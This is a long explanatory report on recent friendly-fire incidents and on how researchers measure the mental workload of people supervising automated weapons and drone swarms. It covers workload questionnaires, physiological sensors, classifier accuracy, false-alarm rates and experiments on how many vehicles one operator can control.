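A Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF problem existed "across the board", not only on the Gettysburg, and that more than 30 surface warships had taken part in the same sustained fighting. Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of units so that they could change their own practices.

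The repairs should reduce the number of friendly aircraft that appear as unknown. Crews will also need a reliable way to tell when the equipment has failed, because they will be less likely to suspect a fault as faults become rarer. Joint training addresses a different weakness, but it works only if ships sail together.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, in the first days of the US war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely. Jennings (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reports that US Central Command attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and said they happened during active combat. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* also lists all three as friendly-fire losses.

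It is less clear who fired. *United States F-15C/E Fleet Update* (2026), a military database page, relays unconfirmed reports that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three jets, probably with heat-seeking missiles, while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. These missiles emit no radar signal, so the F-15E crews would have had no warning.

If those reports are right, a pilot chose the targets, and the incident offers little evidence about people who supervise automated air defences from the ground. If a ground battery fired, its operating mode and what its crew saw would matter. The public facts do not yet support commentators' use of the incident to warn about AI in weapons, and no inquiry has publicly attributed the losses to overload.

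### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and its pilot ejected and survived. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) quotes Central Command's preliminary assessment that the cause was "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft". Iran had launched several drones and missiles at ships and American forces beforehand, and Central Command described the setting as "highly dynamic".

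*U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an unnamed US official confirmed American forces had fired on the jet. But *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet directly. Central Command has not identified the other aircraft or explained the mistake, and its full investigation continues. A "highly dynamic" setting suggests a high task load, but it does not show what the person who fired was doing or how much they could handle.

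Two days after the crash, the Pentagon announced that it would stop using the term "friendly fire" and call such attacks "incorrect targeting". Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said there was nothing friendly about them and that service members deserved accurate terminology. Frank (2026) writes in *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down* that it is unclear whether the change reflects greater precision or a wish to present these incidents differently.

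The new term is in one way less precise, because in ordinary English "incorrect targeting" would also describe a strike on a hospital, although the Pentagon defines it as an attack on US or allied forces by friendly units. It also implies that the error was in the choice of target, but much of what went wrong on the Gettysburg happened earlier, when the ship missed the planning and nobody told the new watch that the IFF was faulty.

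## How mental workload is measured

Nobody measured the mental workload of the crews on the Vincennes and the Gettysburg or in the Patriot batteries, so investigators could only infer it afterwards. In simulators, researchers can ask people how hard they are working, give them a second task and see whether their performance on it suffers, record signals from the heart, eyes and brain, or estimate the workload from the screen and the controls.

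Researchers can usually use these methods to distinguish easy work from hard work when they average results across a group. Detecting that one operator is overloaded at a given moment is much harder. *I think, therefore I hit* (Hamann, Schön and Carstengerdes, 2026) states that aviation still has no valid or reliable method for assessing an operator's state.

### Asking the operator

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), published in 1988. After a task, a person rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales. On the performance scale, a high number means the person thinks they did badly. The person then picks the scale that contributed more to the workload from each of the 15 possible pairs. The number of times they pick a scale is its weight.

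Suppose the operator over the valley has just supervised three munitions while the enemy jammed the radio link:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 85 | 5 | 425 |
| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 90 | 4 | 360 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Performance | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 355 | 15 | 1,155 |

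The weighted score is 1,155 ÷ 15 = 77. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain mean, 355 ÷ 6, or about 59. The weights remove physical demand, which hardly matters to someone sitting at a console, and make mental demand and time pressure count most.

*Continuous Assessment of Mental Workload During Complex Human–Machine Interaction* (Roques, Keriven Serpollet and colleagues, 2025) set the line between low and high workload for helicopter pilots at 47.78, the median of 152 entries for aircraft-piloting tasks in earlier studies. Scores of 59 and 77 would both count as high, but only because they are above that median, and neither marks a point at which the operator becomes dangerous.

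Ratings and errors also do not always rise together. The students who listened to a story found the work more demanding but did about as well, while the tired infantrymen made more errors without rating the shooting as significantly harder. The inverted-U relation does not provide a threshold either, because nobody knows beforehand where its peak lies. To set a threshold, researchers would have to record scores and errors for the same weapon and display, show that errors increase once scores pass a particular value, and find the same pattern in different crews.

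A questionnaire at the end of a task also comes too late to help, and people may not remember how the busiest minute felt. Shorter scales reduce the delay. Some experimenters pause the simulation and ask for a workload rating from 1 to 7, and others put a question on the screen every 90 seconds. An operator on duty could answer such a question during a lull. At the busiest moment, it would be one more message to deal with, although a failure to answer might itself be informative.

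Workload ratings depend partly on the preceding task. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), participants watched seven-second clips of coloured drones flying as a flock, named the colour of the one that vanished, and rated their workload from 1 to 7. The experimenters treat each rating as partly relative to the size of the previous swarm. An operator might well give ten drones a lower workload rating after a swarm of thirty than after a swarm of three.

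People's ratings of their workload also overlap with their ratings of their situation awareness. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 people monitor a simulated self-driving car or drone as up to three other vehicles closed in on it. After each trial, participants completed the NASA-TLX and an awareness questionnaire covering the demands of the situation, their available attention and their understanding. Workload rose and fell with the rated demands in every condition. Wang and colleagues also cite an analysis of control-room operators' ratings in which demand and available attention grouped with the NASA-TLX scales, but understanding did not. A poor overall awareness score may therefore partly reflect the same high workload that the NASA-TLX measures. Looking at understanding separately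 is a better way to check whether workload has reduced awareness, and testing what the operator knows is better still.

### Giving the operator a second task

Experimenters can measure an operator's spare mental capacity by adding a second task, such as pressing a pedal whenever a tone sounds. If the operator responds in 0.5 seconds on a quiet watch but takes 1.5 seconds while guiding two munitions, guiding them takes up attention that was free before. Under load, people respond more slowly on the second task, make more mistakes and miss more signals. A single slow response may be due to chance, so the experimenter needs several tones, which might take a minute.

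This method can expose strain that the main task hides. In Burke's rifle simulator, the strain showed in the students' answers to spoken messages, not in their shooting. But the result depends on which task people prioritize. Someone who takes the tones too seriously will answer them promptly and neglect the munitions. The result also depends on the type of secondary task. If Wickens is right that sight and hearing draw on separate mental resources, responses to tones may not reveal that an operator has too much to look at.

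Researchers can time something the operator has to do anyway, such as acknowledging routine radio calls, since no commander would want to add an artificial task to a watch that might face real missiles. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describes a simulator in which one person commands a swarm of drones and must also mark a zone on the map within two minutes of each incoming message. The software recorded whether the person did so. A late reply shows that the task had to wait, but the operator may have sensibly postponed it because it was the least urgent.

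### Heart, eyes and brain

Bodily signals can indicate mental workload without requiring the operator to answer questions. Mental effort changes the activity of the nerves that control the heart and pupils, so the heart tends to beat faster and more evenly, and the pupils widen. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the voltage that large groups of brain cells produce when they are active together. Software separates the recording into frequency bands. As workload increases, activity in the theta band (4–8 cycles a second) usually rises at the front of the head, and activity in the alpha band (8–12 cycles a second) falls further back. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skull and measures how much returns. This shows the level of oxygen-carrying blood, which rises where the brain is working harder.

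| Signal | Usual change under load | Delay | What else moves it | Use on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate and its variability | Rate rises, most measures of variability fall | A minute or more for variability | Fear, movement, speech, breathing | Practicable with a chest strap |
| Pupil size | Widens | About a second | Changes in light, fatigue | Needs a camera and steady lighting |
| Blinks and gaze | Fewer blinks during visual work, gaze varies by task | Tens of seconds | Dry eyes, screen layout | Needs a camera |
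| EEG | More theta, less alpha | About 2–30 seconds | Drowsiness, muscle movement, shifting electrodes | Possible, but may need frequent recalibration |
| fNIRS | More oxygen-carrying blood | Several seconds | Practice, blood flow in the scalp | Possible with a portable headset |

*A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload* (Tao, Tan and colleagues, 2019) covered 91 studies that tested a total of 78 measures. In 72% of 403 reported results, the measure changed significantly with workload, but no measure worked in every kind of task. The percentage is also weak evidence of how well a measure works for a single operator, because two groups' averages can differ significantly even when their individual readings overlap almost completely.

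Studies sometimes disagree on whether a measure rises or falls with workload. Tao and colleagues report that one common statistic for heart-rate variability, which measures how much each gap between beats differs from the next, usually rose with workload. *Heart Rate Variability and Body Motion as Digital Biomarkers of Task Workload* reports that it fell among 72 US Air Force clinicians in simulated medical flights as they rated the mental demand and time pressure higher. Tao and colleagues also found that people under load rest their eyes on each point for less time, but Roques and colleagues cite a helicopter study that found the opposite. More theta activity can mean either hard work or drowsiness, which call for opposite responses from a commander.

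Heart measures are also slow. Rauffet calculated variability over the last 100 heartbeats, which takes 80 seconds at 75 beats a minute. By either estimate, the Patriot crew had less time than that to judge the Tornado, so a reading taken when they fired would still have included heartbeats from before the emergency. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025) held each level of workload for five minutes to give bodily signals time to respond.

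Hamann (2026), in *Windows into the mind*, notes that researchers often use heart and skin measures to detect stress or arousal, and EEG and fNIRS to measure workload and fatigue. Fear complicates the use of heart rate to measure workload in a weapon crew, because an operator who thinks a missile is approaching will probably have a racing heart even if the task requires little thought.

Practice also changes the readings. Tang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of the mental workload of trainee pilots of remotely operated aircraft*, used fNIRS on 41 trainees who flew a simulated drone between four cities from memory, once a day for five days. The trainees' peak level of oxygen-carrying blood on the left side of the brain fell from 0.40 to 0.19 micromoles per litre. Professional pilots with a median of 15 years' experience had a peak of 0.37. The trainees' low readings probably reflect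 familiarity with the exercise, not greater skill than the professionals. An alarm level set during an operator's first week could therefore be wrong by the second week.

Wearing the sensors is no longer the main obstacle. The Air Force clinicians found their chest straps comfortable, and the straps kept over 90% of the heart data. *Monitoring pilots’ mental workload in real flight conditions using multinomial logistic regression* (Haseeb, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) used EEG from 22 pilots in real flight, recorded through six dry electrodes, which need no gel. An earpiece can also pick up some brain activity. In *A Feasibility Study of Using an In-Ear EEG System*, software distinguished low from high workload with just over 70% accuracy on mental arithmetic and finger tapping. According to *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation*,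 researchers have monitored air traffic controllers by EEG in highly realistic simulations, but the need for frequent recalibration may limit its use at work.

### Reading the screen and the controls

A computer can also estimate workload from the operator's situation and actions. Roques and colleagues recorded nine professional helicopter pilots in a full-motion simulator, but used data from only seven because faulty sensors spoiled the first two recordings. Each pilot flew a routine search for a polluting ship and then a rescue with bad weather, an emergency landing and an engine failure. At key moments the pilots rated their workload aloud from 0 to 100, and the researchers trained software to predict whether each rating was high or low for that pilot.

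Roques and colleagues scored the software by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the software ranks a randomly chosen high-workload moment above a randomly chosen low-workload one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Heart, breathing and eye data gave an AUC of 0.70, the helicopter's movements 0.78, and the pilots' use of the controls 0.76. Combining all the data gave 0.84. How much the pilots moved the pedals and the stick was among the most useful clues.

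The method needs no sensors on the body, and many weapon systems already log button presses, as Aegis did in 1988. The method also responded fairly quickly, using about 50 seconds of data for each estimate. But a helicopter pilot is always moving the controls, while someone supervising an autonomous weapon may not touch them for minutes. An operator who does nothing could be watching closely, daydreaming or unable to decide. The helicopter software appeared to do worse during tasks that did not show up in the flight data.

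A simpler method is to count the work on the screen. Rauffet's team rated difficulty from the number of targets and messages waiting and from how widely the targets were spread. This rating correlated at 0.71 with participants' own ratings of difficulty, while a classifier that used pupil and heart data correlated at only 0.42 with their ratings of workload. Because the two comparisons used different questions, they do not prove that counting is better, but they set a standard that any sensor ought to beat. A count measures only task load, so it does not show whether the operator is rested or exhausted.

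An experienced observer's forecast may not fill that gap. Roques and colleagues asked two professional pilots, both instructors, to predict the NASA-TLX ratings for the rescue flight. Software trained on their forecasts reached an AUC of only 0.62, and the researchers suspect that the instructors could not anticipate what each pilot would find hard.

### Classifiers tested on drone and swarm operators

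In *Electroencephalographic Workload Indicators During Teleoperation of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, Fernandez Rojas, Debie and colleagues (2020) had 16 people fly a simulated drone that led four self-driving ground vehicles to a destination. They varied the quality of the radio link across four conditions, delaying video and vehicle data by one or nine seconds and dropping few or many frames. Software using data from a 14-electrode EEG headset identified the condition about 82% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and their heart rates differed significantly only between the best link and the worst.

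This could mean that EEG is more sensitive than people's own judgement, or that the software detected something other than workload, since a stuttering picture that arrives nine seconds late changes what the eyes and brain process. The testing method adds to the doubt because the software was trained and tested on the same 16 people doing the same task. Successive ten-second EEG samples also overlapped by half, so nearly identical data could have ended up in both the training and test sets.

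Rauffet's team ran a stricter test, training a classifier on the pupil and heart data of 13 participants and trying it on four others. It was right 83% of the time with two levels of workload and 61% with three. The experiment had 22 participants, all men in their twenties who were used to video games. Each commanded a drone swarm that searched for, identified and neutralised hidden vehicles, working for ten minutes with few targets and messages and ten minutes with many.

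Both versions were much less accurate at some workload levels than these totals suggest. The two-level version recognised 96% of high-workload moments but only 55% of low-workload ones, classifying the rest as high. The three-level version recognised just 14% of medium-workload moments. Of the two bodily signals, only pupil size had changed with task difficulty in the earlier analysis. Rauffet's team had kept the room's lighting constant because light also affects pupil size.

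In *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications*, 14 participants carried out a simulated search and rescue with drones, and a classifier estimated their mental workload from physiological features. It was 75% accurate for people whose data it had trained on, but only when the test ignored the order in which the data had arrived. Accuracy was about 60% when the test kept the data in order and used people the classifier had not trained on.

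| Study | People in the analysis | Signals | Result | New people? | New task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez Rojas and colleagues | 16 | EEG | 82%, four levels | No | No |
| Rauffet | 17 | Pupil, heart | 83%, two levels; 61%, three levels | Yes, four | No |
| *Mental Workload Estimation* | 14 | EEG, heart, eyes | About 60% | Yes | No |
| Roques and colleagues (helicopters) | 7 | Heart, breathing, eyes, aircraft, controls | AUC 0.84, two levels | No | No |

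### How accuracy falls outside the laboratory

Brain recordings drift over an hour as electrodes shift and people relax or grow drowsy. If an experimenter records one long easy period and one long hard one, cuts both into short samples and shuffles them, software that classifies workload can distinguish the two periods by the drift alone. It will then score well on the shuffled samples but fail on recordings made the next day.

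Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*. They recorded EEG from 74 people doing the *n*-back task, in which a person says whether each item in a stream matches the one *n* places earlier, and used four kinds of software to sort the samples into two levels of difficulty. When the software trained on only the first part of the session and classified the rest, average accuracy ranged from 59% to 66% across the four. When the data from the same recordings were shuffled, it ranged from 66% to 85%. The software with the largest gain rose from 66% to 85%.

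Pušica, Mijović and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types*, reviewed 83 studies and found that 37% had split their samples at random, so data from the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. They describe one neural network that scored 99% on people it had trained on and 67% on new ones. In that data set, each person had done one block of work and given it one rating, so the network could score well by identifying the person from their EEG.

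It is fair to test classifiers on people they were not trained on, and some do reasonably well. The best result Pušica and colleagues found for such people was 76% accuracy in distinguishing two levels of workload, during multitasking in which only the pace changed. Accuracy passed 80% in an experiment that raised the pace for each person until they made significantly more errors. This is encouraging, because overload should be easier to detect than a modest increase in work.

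Software that estimates mental workload is less accurate on tasks it wasn't trained on. In one experiment with three similar memory tasks, it was right 86–89% of the time within each task but did worse than chance when trained on one and tested on another. When software trained on an *n*-back task was used in a flight simulator, its predictions were unrelated to how difficult the flying was. A crew could hardly calibrate an alarm during an actual attack, so it would have to train the software on exercises and hope that it also worked in combat.

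In an experiment with 26 people, Hamann and colleagues found that EEG recorded during an *n*-back task predicted performance in a complex video game reasonably well. This is some evidence that EEG measures might carry over from one task to another. But predicting how well someone will play is different from predicting when they will be overloaded during the game.

### False alarms

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when overload is rare. Suppose an operator is overloaded for 5% of the minutes worked, and the detector raises an alarm in 85% of those minutes (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 85% of the others (its specificity). About 77% of its alarms would then be false.

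In a watch of 400 minutes, the operator is overloaded for 20 and the detector catches 17 of them. It also raises an alarm in 15% of the other 380 minutes, which is 57 false alarms. Only 17 of the 74 alarms, or about 23%, are right. In general, if *p* is the share of overloaded minutes, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of alarms that are right is

*ps* ÷ [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]

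Patriot crews faced the same base-rate problem when a few real missiles flew among thousands of friendly aircraft. In the example here, the alarm would sound about every five minutes and be wrong three times out of four, so a supervisor would soon stop responding to it. Specificity would have to rise to about 95.5% for half the alarms to be right. If the "high" category in Rauffet's two-level classifier meant overload, and overload were present 5% of the time, only about 10% of its alarms would be right, compared with about a quarter in the example.

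Waiting for two alarms in a row would make the warning more reliable if each minute's error were independent and every overload lasted at least two minutes. About 63% of the double alarms would then be right. But errors caused by fear, a loose electrode or a dim room last longer than a minute, so the second alarm would often repeat the first mistake. Waiting also takes another minute, which an air-defence crew may not have.

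The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. A quiet note to a supervisor does little harm. But an alarm that hands part of the work to software, as happens in some systems for swarm commanders, could take control from an operator who was coping well.

### Why measures disagree, and what a calm reading can hide

The measures disagree partly because they measure different things. A rating reflects what the operator felt and remembers, a second task shows how much capacity was left, a fast heartbeat shows arousal, and a count of targets shows what the situation demanded. The measures also cover different lengths of time. A ten-second crisis may dominate the operator's memory and widen the pupils at once, but barely change a heart measure that covers 80 seconds. Fatigue and workload can also have opposite effects on a signal, as they do on pupil size, so the signal can look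 normal in an operator who is both tired and under a heavy workload.

Measuring workload also does not show whether the operator understands the situation. In some trials, Wang and colleagues gave participants a vest that vibrated to indicate which side a vehicle was approaching from. Participants rated their awareness higher with the vest than with the screens alone, and their workload was no higher. An operator with a bad display could likewise miss something important without working any harder.

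The most dangerous case is an operator who has stopped trying. Pušica and colleagues warn that workload may stop rising once a task exceeds a person's capacity, and that the person may even have a low workload under a high task load. Schroeder and colleagues suspected this in one of their data sets, where people had to compare each letter with the one six places back. They thought the task was nearly impossible and that some participants may have given up, which would have made it less taxing than comparing letters three places back.

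Rauffet saw something similar in the swarm simulator. When the pace rose, participants more often changed how they worked, for instance by departing from the prescribed steps or prioritising some tasks over others. When they reprioritised, their performance fell, but bodily signs of effort did not change significantly.

Suppose an operator normally calls a neighbouring unit before approving each attack, but stops calling after an hour of jamming. With less to do, the operator's pupils narrow, their heart slows, they answer other messages promptly, and they might honestly report that the work has become easier. Every measure of workload improves, even though a friendly patrol has lost the protection of that call. A log of the calls would reveal the problem more directly than any sensor, although it could not show whether the operator listened to the answers.

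Research on workload classifiers has largely set aside overloaded operators. Pušica and colleagues limited their main comparison to work that people could handle, because when people make many errors, their workload is hard to determine. That limit is sensible for comparing software, but it excludes the operators a commander would most want to identify.

### From a high reading to a wrong attack

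Most of these studies train and test their software to predict the difficulty of the task or the person's own rating of their workload. A warning system for deployment decisions would have to predict errors, such as attacking a friendly vehicle or failing to abort. The nearest evidence comes from aviation, where *Towards pre-emptive physiological error classification within airborne environments* reports that EEG and eye-tracking data from nine commercial pilots predicted their errors up to ten seconds in advance, including during real flight. Ten seconds would be enough time to hold back a command to attack, but not to call the neighbouring unit.

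Errors in a multitasking exercise also differ from mistaken attacks. Many of the wrong decisions in the shootdowns came from believing false information, which a crew can do even when its workload is moderate. A sensor in the Gettysburg's combat information center might have detected that people were tired or busy, but it could not have detected that their equipment for recognising friendly aircraft was faulty.

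Before a commander could rely on a reading, researchers would have to show that it:

- predicts wrong attacks and missed aborts, in people and scenarios that the software has not met before
- does so early enough for someone to intervene
- adds something to a simple count of targets, messages and hours on watch
- still works when an operator has stopped checking
- gives few enough false alarms at the rate at which overload really occurs
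- leads to better decisions when crews act on it

Meeting the first requirement alone would take a large experiment. If a study recorded 20 wrong attacks and the reading gave warning before 17 of them, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. To estimate a rate of 85% to within five percentage points, researchers would need roughly 200 wrong attacks. If crews in a simulator made a wrong attack in 2% of their decisions, researchers would have to record about 10,000 decisions to get that many.

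## Experiments with one operator commanding many vehicles

Researchers have used simulated missiles, strike drones and search munitions to test how many vehicles one person can handle. In 2021 the Pentagon's research agency tried a swarm of about a hundred robots in a mock town. The maximum for one person ranged from one vehicle to about a hundred, mainly because the experiments left the operator with very different decisions to make.

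### Fan-out and busy time

The usual estimate of how many vehicles one person can handle is fan-out, which researchers first developed for ground robots. It depends on neglect time (*NT*), which is how long a vehicle can run alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time (*IT*), which is how long the operator needs to restore acceptable performance.

Fan-out = *NT* ÷ *IT* + 1

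Suppose each munition can search alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the operator's attention. While one munition searches alone, the operator has time to attend to four others, so one operator can handle 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5 munitions. This number is called the fan-out.

Each munition takes 15 seconds out of every 75, or 20% of the operator's time, so five would take all of it, and a single radio call would put the operator behind. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy for more than 70% of the time. To stay below 70%, the operator could take three munitions, which fill 60% of the time, but not a fourth, which would bring the total to 80%. Multiplying the fan-out of 5 by 0.7 gives 3.5, which also rounds down to three munitions.

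The formula also assumes that the operator responds at once. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time (*WT*), during which a vehicle needs attention and does not get it:

Fan-out = *NT* ÷ (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

In the example, a wait of 5 seconds cuts the fan-out from five to four, 15 seconds cuts it to three, and 45 seconds cuts it to two. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that anything is wrong.

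Waiting time also depends on the number of vehicles, so a planner cannot put a fixed value for it into the formula. Suppose the quiet spells and the interactions follow exponential distributions with averages of 60 and 15 seconds. By standard queueing theory, a munition that needs attention waits about 7 seconds on average if there are three munitions, 19 seconds if there are five and 49 seconds if there are eight. Lapses of attention lengthen the wait. In an experiment with 74 people, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings found in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* that busier operators left vehicles waiting longer.

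Another reason fan-out is a poor guide to supervised weapons is that it counts a waiting vehicle as one that is performing badly. That is right for a reconnaissance drone circling until someone gives it a new route, but a munition that attacks unless someone stops it does not wait. If the operator has 15 seconds to object and the average wait for the operator's attention is 19, many attacks will go ahead before the operator has looked at them.

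### Four strike drones

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times in a simulator where one person ran four drones sent to destroy enemy air defences. The drones flew themselves along planned routes. The operator changed the plans when something unexpected happened, answered questions from a simulated superior and, in most versions, gave the commands to arm and fire. Twelve people took part, nine of them officers or officer cadets, and each did one easier and one harder half-hour session.

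The experimenters gave three people each one of four kinds of help:

- a table of times and targets
- the same information as a coloured timeline
- the timeline, with warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for moving a strike
- the timeline, with software that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds

Drones waited far longer because the operator had not noticed their problem (264 seconds on average) than because the operator was dealing with another drone (35 seconds). Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. The software counted a problem as unnoticed when a drone needed attention and the operator was doing nothing, so these figures may include time when operators had seen the problem but could not decide what to do.

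When Cummings and Mitchell included these waits in the formula for the harder session, the estimated fan-out fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the kind of help. Cuts of that size would reduce the five munitions in the example to between one and three.

The warnings of busy periods backfired because operators who received them spent so long rearranging the schedule that they lost track of the drones. The revised formula put these operators' capacity below the four drones they were controlling. Software that fired unless the operator vetoed it is the closest match to a supervised autonomous weapon, and even with that software, lost awareness reduced the estimated capacity by 36%.

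These comparisons are weak because only three people tested each kind of help. Cummings and Mitchell also never varied the number of drones, so they calculated the capacities from results with four. The finding that unnoticed problems caused more delay than queues is better supported, because it held in both sessions and the gap was large. It suggests that designers who only speed up each interaction will gain less than fan-out predicts.

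### Redirecting Tomahawk missiles

Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain varied the number of vehicles per operator in an experiment on the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that an operator can redirect in flight, unlike earlier versions. Forty-two Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, which flew themselves. Urgent targets appeared every four minutes in the slower sessions and every two in the faster ones, and the operator had to choose a missile to send to each target.

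Operators controlling 16 missiles performed significantly worse than those controlling 8 or 12, at both speeds, according to Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. The time they spent on tasks had also reached saturation. Air traffic controllers, who also give high-level instructions to aircraft that others fly, show a similar decline at about 16 or 17 aircraft.

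Cummings and Guerlain concluded that performance falls once operators are busy 70% of the time, and that this figure might hold for other systems. It is a sensible planning rule, but the evidence for the exact number is weak. They tested only three quantities of missiles, so the limit for this task could be anywhere from 12 to 15. Busy time also doesn't capture the most serious failure in the four-drone experiment, because an operator who is idle because they haven't noticed a problem will look less busy.

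It is unclear whether the operators of 16 missiles also understood less of what was happening. The experimenters tested situation awareness by sending questions through a chat window, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by 07:30, and used response times to measure workload. Cummings and colleagues report that awareness was significantly worse with 16 missiles. But *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* reports no significant difference in awareness between workload levels, and Cummings suspects that the test was not sensitive enough.

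The chat window was meant to measure participants' work, but it also affected that work. The experimenters had repeatedly told participants to put redirecting missiles first and chat last, but many answered every question before turning to an urgent target. Those who were still typing ten seconds after the alert tended to score lower overall (a correlation of −0.29, accounting for about 9% of the variation in scores). Cummings calls the analysis exploratory because she had not planned it. People who were already struggling may also have turned to chat because it was easier. Still, the behaviour is a warning for real command posts, since US Navy ships were using chat as a main means of communication by 2003.

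### From one vehicle to twelve

In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) reviewed several simulations and compared the largest number of vehicles that one person had handled in each. They found that this number rose as software took over more of the navigation and then more of the mission itself.

| Vehicles | What the operator still did | Most for one person |
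|---|---|---|
| Small drones | Set the route and searched for targets | 1 |
| Small drones with either an autopilot or automatic alerts | One of those tasks with help, the other without | 2 |
| Drones that propose plans | Approved or rejected the plans | 4 |
| Combat drones attacking air defences | Changed plans and managed strikes | 5 |
| Search munitions | Set goals | 8 |
| Aircraft under air traffic control | Kept them safely apart | 11 |
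| Tomahawk missiles | Chose new targets | 12 |

The study of eight search munitions is the closest case in the table to the valley example. The munitions detected targets and coordinated with one another to select which one would attack, which no fielded munition could do at the time. The operator could handle eight because software made most of the decisions about individual targets.

These figures are imprecise because most of the studies relied on expert observers to judge whether the operator was coping, and the reviewers had to estimate afterwards how much each system had automated. For the combat drones, the best number was two to four, based on a calculation that included fuel, missed targets and delays, although performance did not fall sharply until about five. An operator can therefore keep five drones going but achieve less than with three.

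The number of vehicles one operator can handle depends on the task. In a later study, *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, one experienced operator could efficiently supervise up to 15 drones when only checking that the aircraft were working properly. The researchers studied mission and sensor management separately.

The review also describes conflicting results that bear on the choice of weapon mode. In experiments with up to four drones, Heath Ruff and colleagues found that people performed better, and rated their awareness higher, when software waited for approval than when it acted unless vetoed. Cummings and Mitchell found that acting unless vetoed could improve performance in scheduling and carrying out strikes. Both studies used small numbers of drones, so the number does not explain the difference, but the reliability of the software might. Ruff and colleagues included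 unreliable automation, whereas Cummings and Mitchell's software fired only when the drone was armed, at the right target and on time. A veto is a weak safeguard against software that is often wrong, because the operator has to catch every mistake before time runs out.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, studied the question in the field rather than in a simulator. Between 2017 and 2021, its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme held six field exercises with swarms of small drones and ground robots. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes a future in which small infantry units use such swarms. The last exercise took place in a training town at Fort Campbell, on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee.

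Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. Their team's commander had no direct view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town from above. Some vehicles in these exercises were simulated, and the commander controlled them in the same way as the real ones.

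The team had written a mission plan in advance, and the commander started its phases one by one. The commander could also order extra tasks, such as surveying a building. Software then chose suitable robots nearby. The robots planned their own routes, avoided obstacles and could swap places when a drone's battery ran low. A robot that an enemy had put out of action made its own way to a "medic" or back to the start. So the commander decided what the swarm should do and where, but usually left the choice of robots, their routes and the timing of replacements to the system.

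The fan-out formula assumes that each vehicle needs separate attention, so it does not apply to delegation on this scale. If a hundred robots each needed 15 seconds of the commander's attention in turn, each would have to run alone for almost 25 minutes between interactions. By grouping robots that shared a task, the commander could deal with a handful of groups instead.

The robots also judged who was an enemy, the judgment that went wrong on the Vincennes and the Gettysburg. Printed tags around the town stood for enemies, bombs and civilians. A robot read the code on a tag, looked it up in a table and responded to what it stood for. None of the robots fired a real weapon. The exercise showed that one person can direct a hundred robots through a mission. Because a printed code leaves little doubt about who is an enemy, it did not test whether that person would notice a robot attacking the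 wrong target.

### How often the commander was overloaded

Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload from wearable sensors and a noise meter, using measurements that included heart-rate variability, posture and speech. Every five seconds, software used the latest data to estimate mental, listening, speaking and physical workload separately. It took its estimate of visual workload from an existing model of a similar task, then combined all five estimates with equal weight. A score of 60 or more counted as overload and a score under 25 as underload. Both limits came from earlier laboratory work.

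The score was in the overload range for 3.2% of 12,181 usable estimates. If each estimate stands for five seconds, that is about 32 minutes out of 17 hours. Julie Adams said in an Oregon State University news release (2024) that the commanders frequently entered the overload range, "but just for a few minutes at a time", and still completed their missions.

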